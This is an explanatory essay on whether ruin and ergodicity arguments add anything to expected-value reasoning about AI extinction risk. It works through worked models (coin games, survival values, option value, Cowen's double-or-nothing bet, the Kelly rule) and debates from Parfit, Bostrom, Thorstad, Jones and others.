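# Do ruin and ergodicity arguments add anything to expected value in judging AI risk?

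## What are ruin, ergodicity and expected value, and what is the dispute about AI?

The usual way to compare risky choices is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A decision-maker who follows this rule picks the option with the highest expected value. Some writers hold that the rule fails for gambles that could end in human extinction, such as building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. They draw on theories of ruin, a loss that ends all further gains, and ergodicity, the question of whether an average over many copies of a process matches what happens to a single copy over a long time. Their critics answer that expected value handles extinction correctly if the calculation counts everything extinction would destroy.

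Gambling language is also common in the public argument about AI. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reported a warning in those terms from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

### Expected value and expected utility

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and costs $60 on tails. Its expected value is half of $100 minus half of $60, or $20. Somebody whose rent is due tomorrow may still sensibly refuse it, and expected utility is the standard way of making room for that refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

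EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is an act, o is a possible outcome of A, P_A(o) is the probability of o if one does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number representing how strongly the decision-maker prefers it.

A 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli shows how the utility function U affects a choice. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that a rich man could reasonably buy it but a pauper could not. If utility is the square root of wealth and a poor man has only 9,000 ducats, keeping the money gives him a utility of about 95, while buying the ticket gives him an expected utility of half of 141, or about 71. The square root is a concave utility function, meaning that each further unit of gain adds less utility than the last. A bounded utility function has a ceiling that no gain,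 however large, can exceed.

The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's main example, a walker facing a 60% chance of rain assigns 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to walking dry without one. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. If the walker instead assigns the same three outcomes 2, 4 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Similarly, most people would rank extinction at or near the bottom, but very little follows from that ranking until somebody specifies how far below the other outcomes it lies.

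### Absorbing states and ruin

A simple model of extinction has two states, "alive" and "extinct". At each step, a process that is "alive" becomes "extinct" with probability p and stays "alive" with probability 1 − p. Once it is "extinct", it stays that way, so mathematicians call "extinct" an absorbing state. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that ends all further gains.

If the risk p is the same in every period, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)^n. *The lethal reality hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about why civilizations might die out, applies this to a 1% risk per century. The chance of survival is about 90% over 1,000 years, 37% over 10,000 years and 0.004% over 100,000 years. These figures depend on p staying constant. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%.

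*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a choice with an absorbing state. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses a point for each time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on every trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and it earns nothing after that.

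Expected value per trip fails here, but the ranking reverses when the expected points are added up over a long run of deliveries. For any plan of 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total, because the total reflects all the deliveries lost if the robot is wrecked. The per-trip figure is a myopic expected value, which counts near-term gains and losses but leaves out the future that destruction removes. Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these two calculations people mean when they attack expected value.

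### Ensemble averages and time averages

The question of ergodicity began in nineteenth-century physics. Ole Peters's *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) recounts how Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell needed the average of a quantity over time but instead used its average over an ensemble, an imagined collection of weighted states of the same system. The two averages are equal if a single system, over a long enough time, visits each state in proportion to its weight.

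An expected value is an ensemble average, which is the average over many copies of a process at one moment. A time average is the average over a long time in a single copy. A quantity is ergodic if the two averages are equal.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin game to show how much they can differ. A player starts with $1 and repeatedly bets their whole fortune on the toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The mean factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

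After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 and $0.36. Their average is $1.1025, or 1.05 squared, which matches an expected gain of 5% a round. But only one of the four leaves the player ahead. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, which is a loss of roughly 5%.

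By round 100, expected wealth is about $131, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has half a cent. About 14% of players have more than they started with. More than half of the $131 average comes from players who threw at least 71 heads, and fewer than two players in 100,000 do that. The expected value is correct as an average over all players, but nearly all of them have far less.

Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but the growth rate of its logarithm is, averaging about −0.053 a round both across players and over one player's history. Ergodicity is therefore a property of a particular quantity in a particular process, and the statement that "the world is non-ergodic" specifies neither.

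A lack of ergodicity is also different from ruin. Peters leads a research programme to rebuild economics around time averages. Its website, the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, lists absorbing states as one way the two averages can differ. They also differ in the coin game, which has no absorbing state. The player's fortune shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and a lucky streak could always restore it.

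The simple model with two states, "alive" and "extinct", behaves differently again. If each century of survival is worth the same and the risk per century never changes, the time average along a single history falls to zero, since extinction comes sooner or later and is permanent. The expected value of a far-off century also falls to zero, because hardly any copies survive that long. The two averages differ at any early date, so the process is not ergodic under Baumann and colleagues' strict definition, but it is under their weaker one, which compares the averages only in the long run. The ensemble average here reflects the eventual ruin, whereas in the coin game it grows without limit even as almost every player goes broke.

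### Which outcomes of AI could be absorbing

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints, which can overlap. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent human disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though they could still be numerous and well off. This could happen without a disaster if institutions handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could reverse the arrangement.

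An absorbing state must be permanent, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not be absorbing if the survivors could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a collapse lasting centuries may be recoverable, and that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment in their sense as long as people can still take those decisions back.

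Extinction is an absorbing state almost by definition, but calling collapse or disempowerment absorbing is a forecast, and a small error in that forecast completely changes the long-run result. Suppose civilization has a 1% chance of collapsing in any century and, once collapsed, a 1% chance of recovering in any century. Over the long run, it would spend half its time in each state. That would be terrible, but neither state is absorbing, so an argument that relies on there being no way back does not apply.

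Absorbing states can also be good. A reader commenting on *The lethal reality hypothesis* observed that a highly competent "singleton", a single authority able to suppress every rival, would be somewhat absorbing, and that a civilization with fully mature technology would probably face little further risk of extinction. If AI could lead to a state like that, building it is a gamble in which the good and bad outcomes could both be permanent.

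### The two claims and the reply

The case against expected value consists of two claims, which writers often run together.

One claim is that absorbing states need different reasoning from ordinary gains and losses. Its strongest form is a strict ruin rule, which forbids any avoidable chance of ruin, whatever the benefit. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, come close to this when they demand scientific near-certainty of safety before anyone takes an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation–Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, gives a formal version. In it, any payoff an analyst assigns to the time after an irreversible failure is an arbitrary addition to the problem, so survival has to come before performance.

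The other claim is that ensemble averages are the wrong tool because there is only one civilization, on one path. An expected value averages over many hypothetical copies, but nobody can collect the winnings of the copies that got lucky. Peters and Gell-Mann make this point about individuals and their money, arguing that decision-makers "have no access to ensembles". *The lethal reality hypothesis* extends it to civilizations, but treats AI as at most one example of a much more general danger.

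A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks averages over copies mislead a lone player will object to the coin game, even though no loss in that game is final. Someone else might want an absolute veto on human extinction even if a thousand other civilizations were sure to survive.

The opposing reply, the redundancy argument, is that ruin reasoning adds nothing once expected value counts the full harm of extinction. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, the ordinary sum of expected welfare includes a survival term that drops from 1 to 0 at extinction and stays there, so the sum already counts the whole future as lost.

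Deciding what to count in that loss requires a moral judgment. On the total view, all lives count equally, including those of people who may never exist, so extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count. Extinction is still terrible for everybody alive at the time, but people who never exist lose nothing by it. Two people who accept the redundancy argument can therefore assign very different losses to extinction.

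The dispute is about how to decide, and it doesn't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, which covers all causes and includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability. Neither choice commits anyone to a side in the dispute. Two officials might agree that an AI project carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of large benefits, but use different rules to decide. One follows a strict ruin rule and refuses the project however large the benefits are. The other weighs the benefits against 1% of the value of everything extinction would destroy, and also refuses if the future at stake is large enough.

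## Does expected value already count everything extinction would destroy?

According to the redundancy argument, appeals to ruin are useful only for correcting calculations that leave out the future, such as the per-trip figure for the delivery robot. A small model shows to what extent this is true.

### The value of surviving another year

Let v be the value of one year of humanity's existence, r the yearly chance of extinction, and V the value of being alive at the start of a year, including everything that might follow. Extinction is worth zero in that year and in every later one. Then

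V = v + (1 − r)V

Being alive brings this year's value plus, with probability 1 − r, the value of being alive next year. The same V stands on both sides because next year looks just like this one. Subtracting (1 − r)V from each side leaves rV = v, so

V = v/r

With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000v.

Now suppose a project brings a benefit of 5v straight away and then causes extinction with probability q. The benefit adds 5v and the risk subtracts q × 1,000v, so the project is worth having only if q is below 0.5%. Somebody using myopic expected value, who counts only the loss of one year, sets 5v against at most 1v and accepts the project at any risk, including certain extinction. (If only survivors received the benefit, the limits would be about 0.498% for the full calculation and 83% for the myopic one.)

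The full calculation contains no special rule about ruin. It accounts for permanence by assigning zero value to every year after extinction, whereas a civilization that could recover would have some chance of getting back to V. Kirk objected that any payoff assigned to the time after an irreversible failure is arbitrary, but the calculation depends only on the difference between that payoff and the value of a year with people. If an empty year has value k instead of zero, extinction reduces total value by v − k for each year lost, or (v − k)/r overall. The calculation therefore needs a judgment about how much better a year with people is than a year without them. That moral judgment is contestable, and someone who thought most future lives would be miserable might even reverse its sign, but it isn't an arbitrary addition to the problem.

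The limit on q depends heavily on how much of the future the decision-maker counts:

| What the decision-maker counts | Value at stake | Highest extinction risk worth taking for a benefit of 5v |
|---|---|---|
| This year only | v | Any |
| The remaining lives of people alive today, about 40 years each | 40v | 12.5% |
| The whole future, with a 1% risk every year | 100v | 5% |
| The whole future, with a one in six risk every century | 549v | 0.9% |
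| The whole future, with a 0.1% risk every year | 1,000v | 0.5% |
| A billion years of survival | 1,000,000,000v | 0.0000005% |

The 40v row is roughly what a person-affecting view implies. The one in six is Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century. The example applies it to every later century too, although Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through the present period. Every row except the first is a complete calculation on some view of what counts. The redundancy argument therefore implies that the level of caution about AI should come from v, r and a view about whose lives count, with no separate principle about ruin, but it doesn't imply any particular level.

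### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's exchange rate

Philosophers counted the lost future as part of the harm of extinction long before the current argument about AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history.

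Parfit expected classical utilitarians to object to extinction because of the happiness that would be lost. He expected people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness to object too, because of the loss of future achievements in science, the arts and the search for a just world.

However, the size of the difference depends on r, the yearly extinction risk. Suppose survivors of the 99% war take 300 years to rebuild, and those years are worth almost nothing. If r is 0.1%, the war destroys about 259v and killing the remaining 1% destroys another 741v, so Parfit's ranking holds, with the second loss about three times the first. If r is 1%, the first loss is 95v and the second only 5v, because humanity would probably have died out before it finished rebuilding. Parfit's "very much greater" therefore requires humanity to have a long expected future as well as a habitable planet.

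The same condition applies to Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. Each year of delay wastes energy from the stars that could have supported an enormous number of worthwhile lives, so a utilitarian might want technology to advance as fast as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years uses up only 1% of a billion-year future. Bostrom noted that speed matters much more if only people already alive count, since they may die before the benefits arrive.

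This exchange rate is 1% of the expected length of the future. If humanity can expect 1,000 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay. That would still be a long pause for AI developers, but the argument for a ten-year pause could fail if the pause cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, which would justify only about one year. Bostrom's figure of ten million years requires assuming both that extinction is permanent and that the future would otherwise be very long.

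### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Ruin arguments often assume that an irreversible step deserves more caution than a reversible one. Economists have been able to include this in expected value since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions that permanently destroy something. The extra value of waiting to learn more before taking such a step is called quasi-option value, or often just option value.

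The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can clear for farming or preserve. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if its ecological value is high and 60 if it is low, but nobody yet knows which is true. The government can also wait until it knows, and clearing the forest then would be worth 140 in total.

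Suppose that a forest is equally likely to have a high or low value, and that clearing it now is worth 200. Preserving it forever has an expected value of 190, so a simple comparison favours clearing. But a government that waits will preserve the forest if its value is high, which yields 320, and clear it if its value is low, which yields 140. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 230, the highest of the three options. The calculation includes no aversion to risk, and as the OECD points out, the rule is "still based on expected values".

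The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the future is worth 1,000v and a new system would bring a benefit of 25v with a 2% risk of extinction. Building it now has a net value of 25v − 20v, or 5v. Suppose also that the 2% is an average, because researchers think the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, and that they could find out which with ten years of work. If they wait, they will build the system only if it is safe, since a 4% risk means an expected loss of 40v. Waiting is worth about 12v, allowing for the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime. Building now is therefore better than never building the system, but much worse than waiting. If the researchers learned nothing in those ten years, though, waiting would be slightly worse than building now.

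An expected value calculation that covers every stage of a decision already includes option value. The OECD quotes an environmental economics textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which says that calculating option value separately "would be redundant" for someone who already follows the best sequential strategy. This is a small-scale version of the redundancy argument. A rule of extra caution about irreversible steps helps people who would otherwise compare only acting now with never acting, but it adds nothing if they have already considered acting later.

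The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposing that regulators treat precautions against irreversible harm as buying an option. He also defended special precautions against catastrophe, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, an error that precaution would help correct. His other reason, the distinction between risks with known probabilities and uncertainty without them, is harder to reconcile with the view that ruin arguments add nothing to expected value.

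In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik rejected the popular form of the precautionary principle, under which people should assume the worst until somebody proves otherwise. Taken literally, this means treating a pesticide that probably causes cancer and one that shows no sign of doing so as equally dangerous. Tomasik still favored caution about new technology. If a transformative technology such as molecular nanotechnology works, people can have it for billions of years, so they lose little by going slowly, while a mistake could be permanent. Tomasik also saw a limit to this caution, because careful developers who fall too far behind careless ones can't protect anybody.

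### Why a dangerous world lowers the price of extinction

When the yearly risk in the model rises from 0.1% to 1%, V falls from 1,000v to 100v, and the acceptable risk for a benefit of 5v rises from 0.5% to 5%. Expected value therefore allows bigger gambles when the world is already more dangerous. The logic is the same as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, where a dying patient has less to lose, though many people will find the result backwards.

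The philosopher David Thorstad developed a related argument in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Ord. In the model, v is the value of a century, r is the risk per century, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is one century's value less than in the equation above. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one.

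If people can reduce the risk in this century alone, halving it is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, so the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v, a hundred times as much, if it is 0.2%. Many people who want to put extinction risk first also believe that the risk is very high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk weakens the case for putting it first.

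The problem remains even if future centuries become more valuable. If a century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v at a background risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5v at 20%.

Reducing a high risk can still be very valuable if the risk will soon become very low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v, but it is worth only 3v if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short dangerous period weak. For instance, growing wisdom would have to reduce the risk many times over, and he sees no sign of a mechanism that strong.

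Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Suppose, in the yearly model, that AI would halve the yearly extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.05% if it goes well. The future after success is then worth 2,000v instead of 1,000v, and building AI beats never building it at any extinction risk below 50%. This calculation already counts the value of the future, and that value supports the gamble, yet someone who follows a strict ruin rule would refuse it. Waiting may still be better than either building now or never building, if it would make the project safer.

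Leaving out background risk can also make safety spending look far more cost-effective than it is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They put 10^16 years of life at stake, which assumes that a population of ten billion lasts a million years and faces no other extinction risk. Under one of their estimates of the biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, against a benchmark of about $100 for the best work in global health. With a total risk of 1% per century, the original figures barely change.

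Myopic expected value leaves out V, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie included the future but not the chance of failing to reach it. Defenders of the redundancy argument can reasonably call both incomplete expected-value calculations. But their argument then holds only if somebody estimates r correctly for every later century, including the risks that people will choose to run in those centuries.

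### What published calculations count

In practice, people who weigh extinction risks often leave out most of the future. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explained why a mathematician might join a new AI safety institute. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure is a thousandth of the world's population, so it includes only people alive now.

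If humanity can expect another 1,000 years at its present size, the same 0.1% saves about eight billion years of life, or roughly 100 million lives of 80 years each. Gowers needed only the smaller figure, since saving eight million lives is enough to justify a lot of work in mathematics. But that figure would be a poor basis for setting the risk limit on a project that promised to save 20 million lives, which is more than eight million but far less than 100 million.

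An older estimate of the cost of human extinction is very low. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham recounts that the judge Richard Posner put it at $600 trillion in 2004, "very conservatively". Even if none of it is assigned to people born later, that is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, while American regulators value a single life at about $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) leaves out future generations to see how much spending people alive today could justify for their own sake. He compares the pleasure of consuming more now with the chance of losing the rest of one's life. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces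 the risk.

In Jones's main case, AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

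These results weaken one practical argument for a special rule about ruin, namely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't take extinction seriously unless it gives enormous weight to people who don't exist yet. Even a selfish version can justify spending far more than governments do. (Jones's earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma", asks what extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.)

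Counting later generations still changes the answer. When Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present population, spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. About twelve lifetimes fit end to end into 1,000 years, and putting twelve such generations into Jones's equation gives spending of roughly half of GDP. Spending rises more slowly than the value at stake because each further dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. In a yes-or-no decision about whether to run a risk, by contrast, making V twelve times as large cuts the highest acceptable risk to a twelfth of what it was.

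### When the loss would be infinite

Some defenders of ergodicity arguments claim that expected value breaks down altogether for extinction. If future people count as much as present ones and the yearly risk is constant, they argue, the loss is infinite. This is a mathematical mistake. With a constant risk λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). If each year is worth a constant amount U, the total is

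∫ U e^(−λt) dt = U/λ

with t running from zero to infinity. This is v/r again in continuous form. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the loss is 1,000U, with no discounting of future people at all.

For the total to be infinite at that risk, the value of a year would have to grow by about 0.1% a year forever, which would multiply it by about 10^43 after 100,000 years. Settling space wouldn't be enough, since the volume that people can reach at a limited speed grows only with the cube of time. If value grew in proportion to that volume, the total would still be finite, at about 6 trillion times the value of the first year.

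Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives a general version of the sum in which both risk and value can change every year:

E(w) = Σ [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_t)] · v_t

An expected value calculation multiplies each year's value, v_t, by the chance of surviving that long. Rethink Priorities' summary of this work, *How bad would human extinction be?*, covers 20 combinations of risk and growth, including declining risks and value that grows with the cube of time. In all 20, reducing the risk has finite value, even over an endless future.

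The total, V, can be infinite if the risk falls towards zero quickly enough. In the earlier example, where a 1% risk halves every century, V is infinite if the universe lasts forever and every century has the same value. A project with a 1% extinction risk then has the same infinite expected loss as one with a 2% risk, so expected value cannot rank them, although the 2% risk is plainly worse. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would cause the same trouble. Muñoz Morán allows for a fixed date at which the universe ends, which makes the total finite as long as each year's value is finite. Without such a date, a defender of expected value needs a further rule for comparing infinite futures.

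## Does repeating a good gamble make it a bad one?

The gambles discussed so far are each taken once. Critics of expected value often prefer a case where someone keeps taking the same favourable gamble with the whole world at stake. Maximising expected value then seems to mean gambling until everyone is dead.

### Cowen's double-or-nothing game

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that one should. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing.

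Bankman-Fried accepted the game on the condition that the two Earths could not interact, because if they could, people from the first might have settled the second anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game whose prize doubles with each toss it lasts, so its expected value is infinite although most players win very little.) Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

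Cowen put the same bet to William MacAskill in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022). MacAskill's intuition was not to give up one galaxy full of the best possible lives for an even chance of filling all 20 billion galaxies that people could reach. But he found this hard to defend, because it seemed to require that the future is already close to an upper bound of value. He also gives weight to several moral views, so he would want much better odds than 51/49. Cowen offered him 90/10 if they played 200 times.

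### What happens over 200 rounds

Start with one world and let W be the number of worlds after n rounds at 90/10. A single loss destroys everything, so W is 2^n if the player wins every round and zero otherwise. The chance of winning every round is 0.9^n, and therefore

E(W) = 0.9^n × 2^n = 1.8^n

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Worlds if so | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
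| 1 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 1,024 | 357 |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5.8 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.1 × 10^51 |

At Cowen's original odds, the expected number of worlds grows by only 2% a round. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, and the chance that anyone survives is about 1 in 840.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, simulated the 90/10 game for 500 worlds. The last surviving world was ruined at round 59, which is unsurprising because the expected number of survivors at that point is about one. The contributor concluded that no consequentialist would sign up for 200 rounds, and that ergodicity explains why.

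The simulation fits the expected value rather well until the last surviving history loses. A single survivor at round 59 has grown to 2^59 worlds, and dividing that by 500 gives an average of 1.2 × 10^15, the same as the figure in the table. After the survivor loses, the average stays at zero. By round 200 the whole expected value comes from one history in 1.4 billion. A simulation of 500 histories will almost never include such a history, so it can't be used to check the expected value, which is still correct.

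As n grows, E(W) grows without limit while the chance of survival falls to zero. Someone who never stops playing will, with probability 1, eventually lose and end up with nothing, so the expectation of the limit is zero even though the limit of the expectations is infinite. Swapping a limit and an expectation is valid only under certain conditions, such as when some quantity with a finite expectation is always at least as large as W. No such quantity exists here, because each round moves the expected value into a smaller set of histories with larger prizes.

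This causes a problem for anyone who values worlds linearly, meaning that two worlds are exactly twice as good as one. A plan to stop after n rounds is worth 1.8^n, so stopping one round later is always worth 80% more, and there is no best place to stop. But a player who decides each time to play one more round will never stop, and that plan is worth zero, less than any other.

The problem arises only if the number of rounds is unlimited, though. If the game ends after 200, a linear valuer does best by playing all 200, having already taken the near certainty of extinction into account and accepted it. Committing to the 200 rounds in advance is the same as entering a single lottery with a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of 2^200 worlds. Anyone who thinks repetition changes the verdict would have to judge the same lottery differently depending on whether it takes place in one draw or in 200 stages.

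A better reason for refusing the package is that it is almost certain to lose, and two worlds may not be twice as good as one. MacAskill told Cowen that he also doubts expected value when the probabilities are tiny and the prizes enormous, though he noted that a single 51/49 round isn't such a case. A package of two hundred rounds at 90/10 certainly is. But someone who refuses the package and then accepts each round as it comes ends up taking the same gamble, so anyone with these doubts needs to decide in advance when to stop.

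### Does any decision about AI look like this?

In Cowen's game, every win doubles the value of the entire future. Most benefits of AI would be far smaller. In the earlier model, where a year is worth v and the future is worth 1,000v, a benefit of 5v raises the future's value by half a percent.

The closest match is the AI system in the earlier example, which either kills everyone or permanently halves the yearly extinction risk, doubling the value of the future. That is a true double-or-nothing bet, but nobody could repeat it 200 times. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, about 20 doublings take the expected future from 1,000 years to that limit. Settling space would allow more, but even going from one galaxy to 20 billion takes only about 34 doublings. Cowen avoids this limit by placing the new worlds "somewhere else".

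A more realistic series of gambles would bring similar benefits each time. Suppose each year brings a new system with an immediate benefit of 5v and a 0.4% risk of extinction. Taking this gamble once is worthwhile because the expected loss is 4v. Taking it every year makes each year worth 6v and raises the total yearly risk to about 0.5%, so the future is worth about 1,201v instead of 1,000v. Expected value still favours the gamble every year, even though humanity would last only about 200 years on average instead of 1,000.

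Many people will find that result as unattractive as Cowen's game. But they are rejecting the trade of 1,000 ordinary years for 200 years that are six times as good. Repetition hasn't made the calculation wrong. Repetition would matter more if the benefits shrank while the risk stayed the same, because a gamble that was good at first would then become bad, but recalculating the expected value would show that too.

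### The Kelly rule

Gamblers who can choose the size of their bets don't have to stake everything. In 1956, John L. Kelly published a rule for how much to stake. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* recounts.

The derivation is short. Let q = 1 − p be the chance of losing and f the fraction staked each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* gives the resulting wealth after S wins and F losses as the starting wealth times

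(1 + f)^S × (1 − f)^F

Over many bets, the share of wins approaches p and the share of losses approaches q. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows at an average rate per bet of

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f)

The slope of this function is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − f) = q(1 + f), and since p + q = 1, the solution is

f = p − q

The Kelly stake is 2% of wealth at Cowen's 51/49 and 80% at 90/10. The forum essay *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) offers readers a 75% chance of doubling any stake they choose and predicts that their first choice will be far too low. The Kelly stake for that bet is half their wealth.

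The following table compares three stakes over ten rounds at 90/10, for a player who starts with $1.

| Stake each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.40 | $4.10 | 0% |
| 80% (Kelly) | $141 | $40 | 0% |
| 100% | $357 | $0 | 65% |

A Kelly bettor always keeps some money in reserve, so they never go broke if money is finely divisible. As the number of rounds grows, their chance of finishing ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction approaches 1. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, says the rule also maximizes the median and minimizes the time needed to reach a large goal, but warns that it can require extremely large bets. On an even-money bet with a 90% chance of winning, a Kelly bettor stakes 80% of their money, so two losses in a row leave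 them with 4%.

The rule doesn't maximize average wealth. All-in betting has the highest average in the table, for the same reason that Cowen's game has such a high expected value.

### Technology as an all-in bet

The Kelly rule entered the argument about AI through a dispute about nuclear power. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, recalled the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who were sure they were saving the world by fighting nuclear energy. He thought they had forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so helped cause dangerous climate change. He offered this as a reason to distrust confident demands to shut AI down.

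The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that technology in general is a great bet, but that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet. A society that tries gasoline, refrigerants and new medicines will sometimes do harm, but each loss is limited, so it will still end up much better off than one that tries nothing. Building a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything. A gambler who goes all in on each of ten tosses of a fair coin has nothing left in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. If the payouts are good enough, this strategy has the highest average winnings, but Alexander pointed out that the average comes entirely from a tiny fraction of cases with absurdly large winnings.

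The argument explains how someone can regret the opposition to nuclear power and still oppose a race to build superintelligence. Readers replied that the anti-nuclear activists could have said the same, since many of them also feared a catastrophe without limit. The difference then depends on the factual claim that reactor failures are bounded in a way that AI failures are not, and Kelly's mathematics can't establish that.

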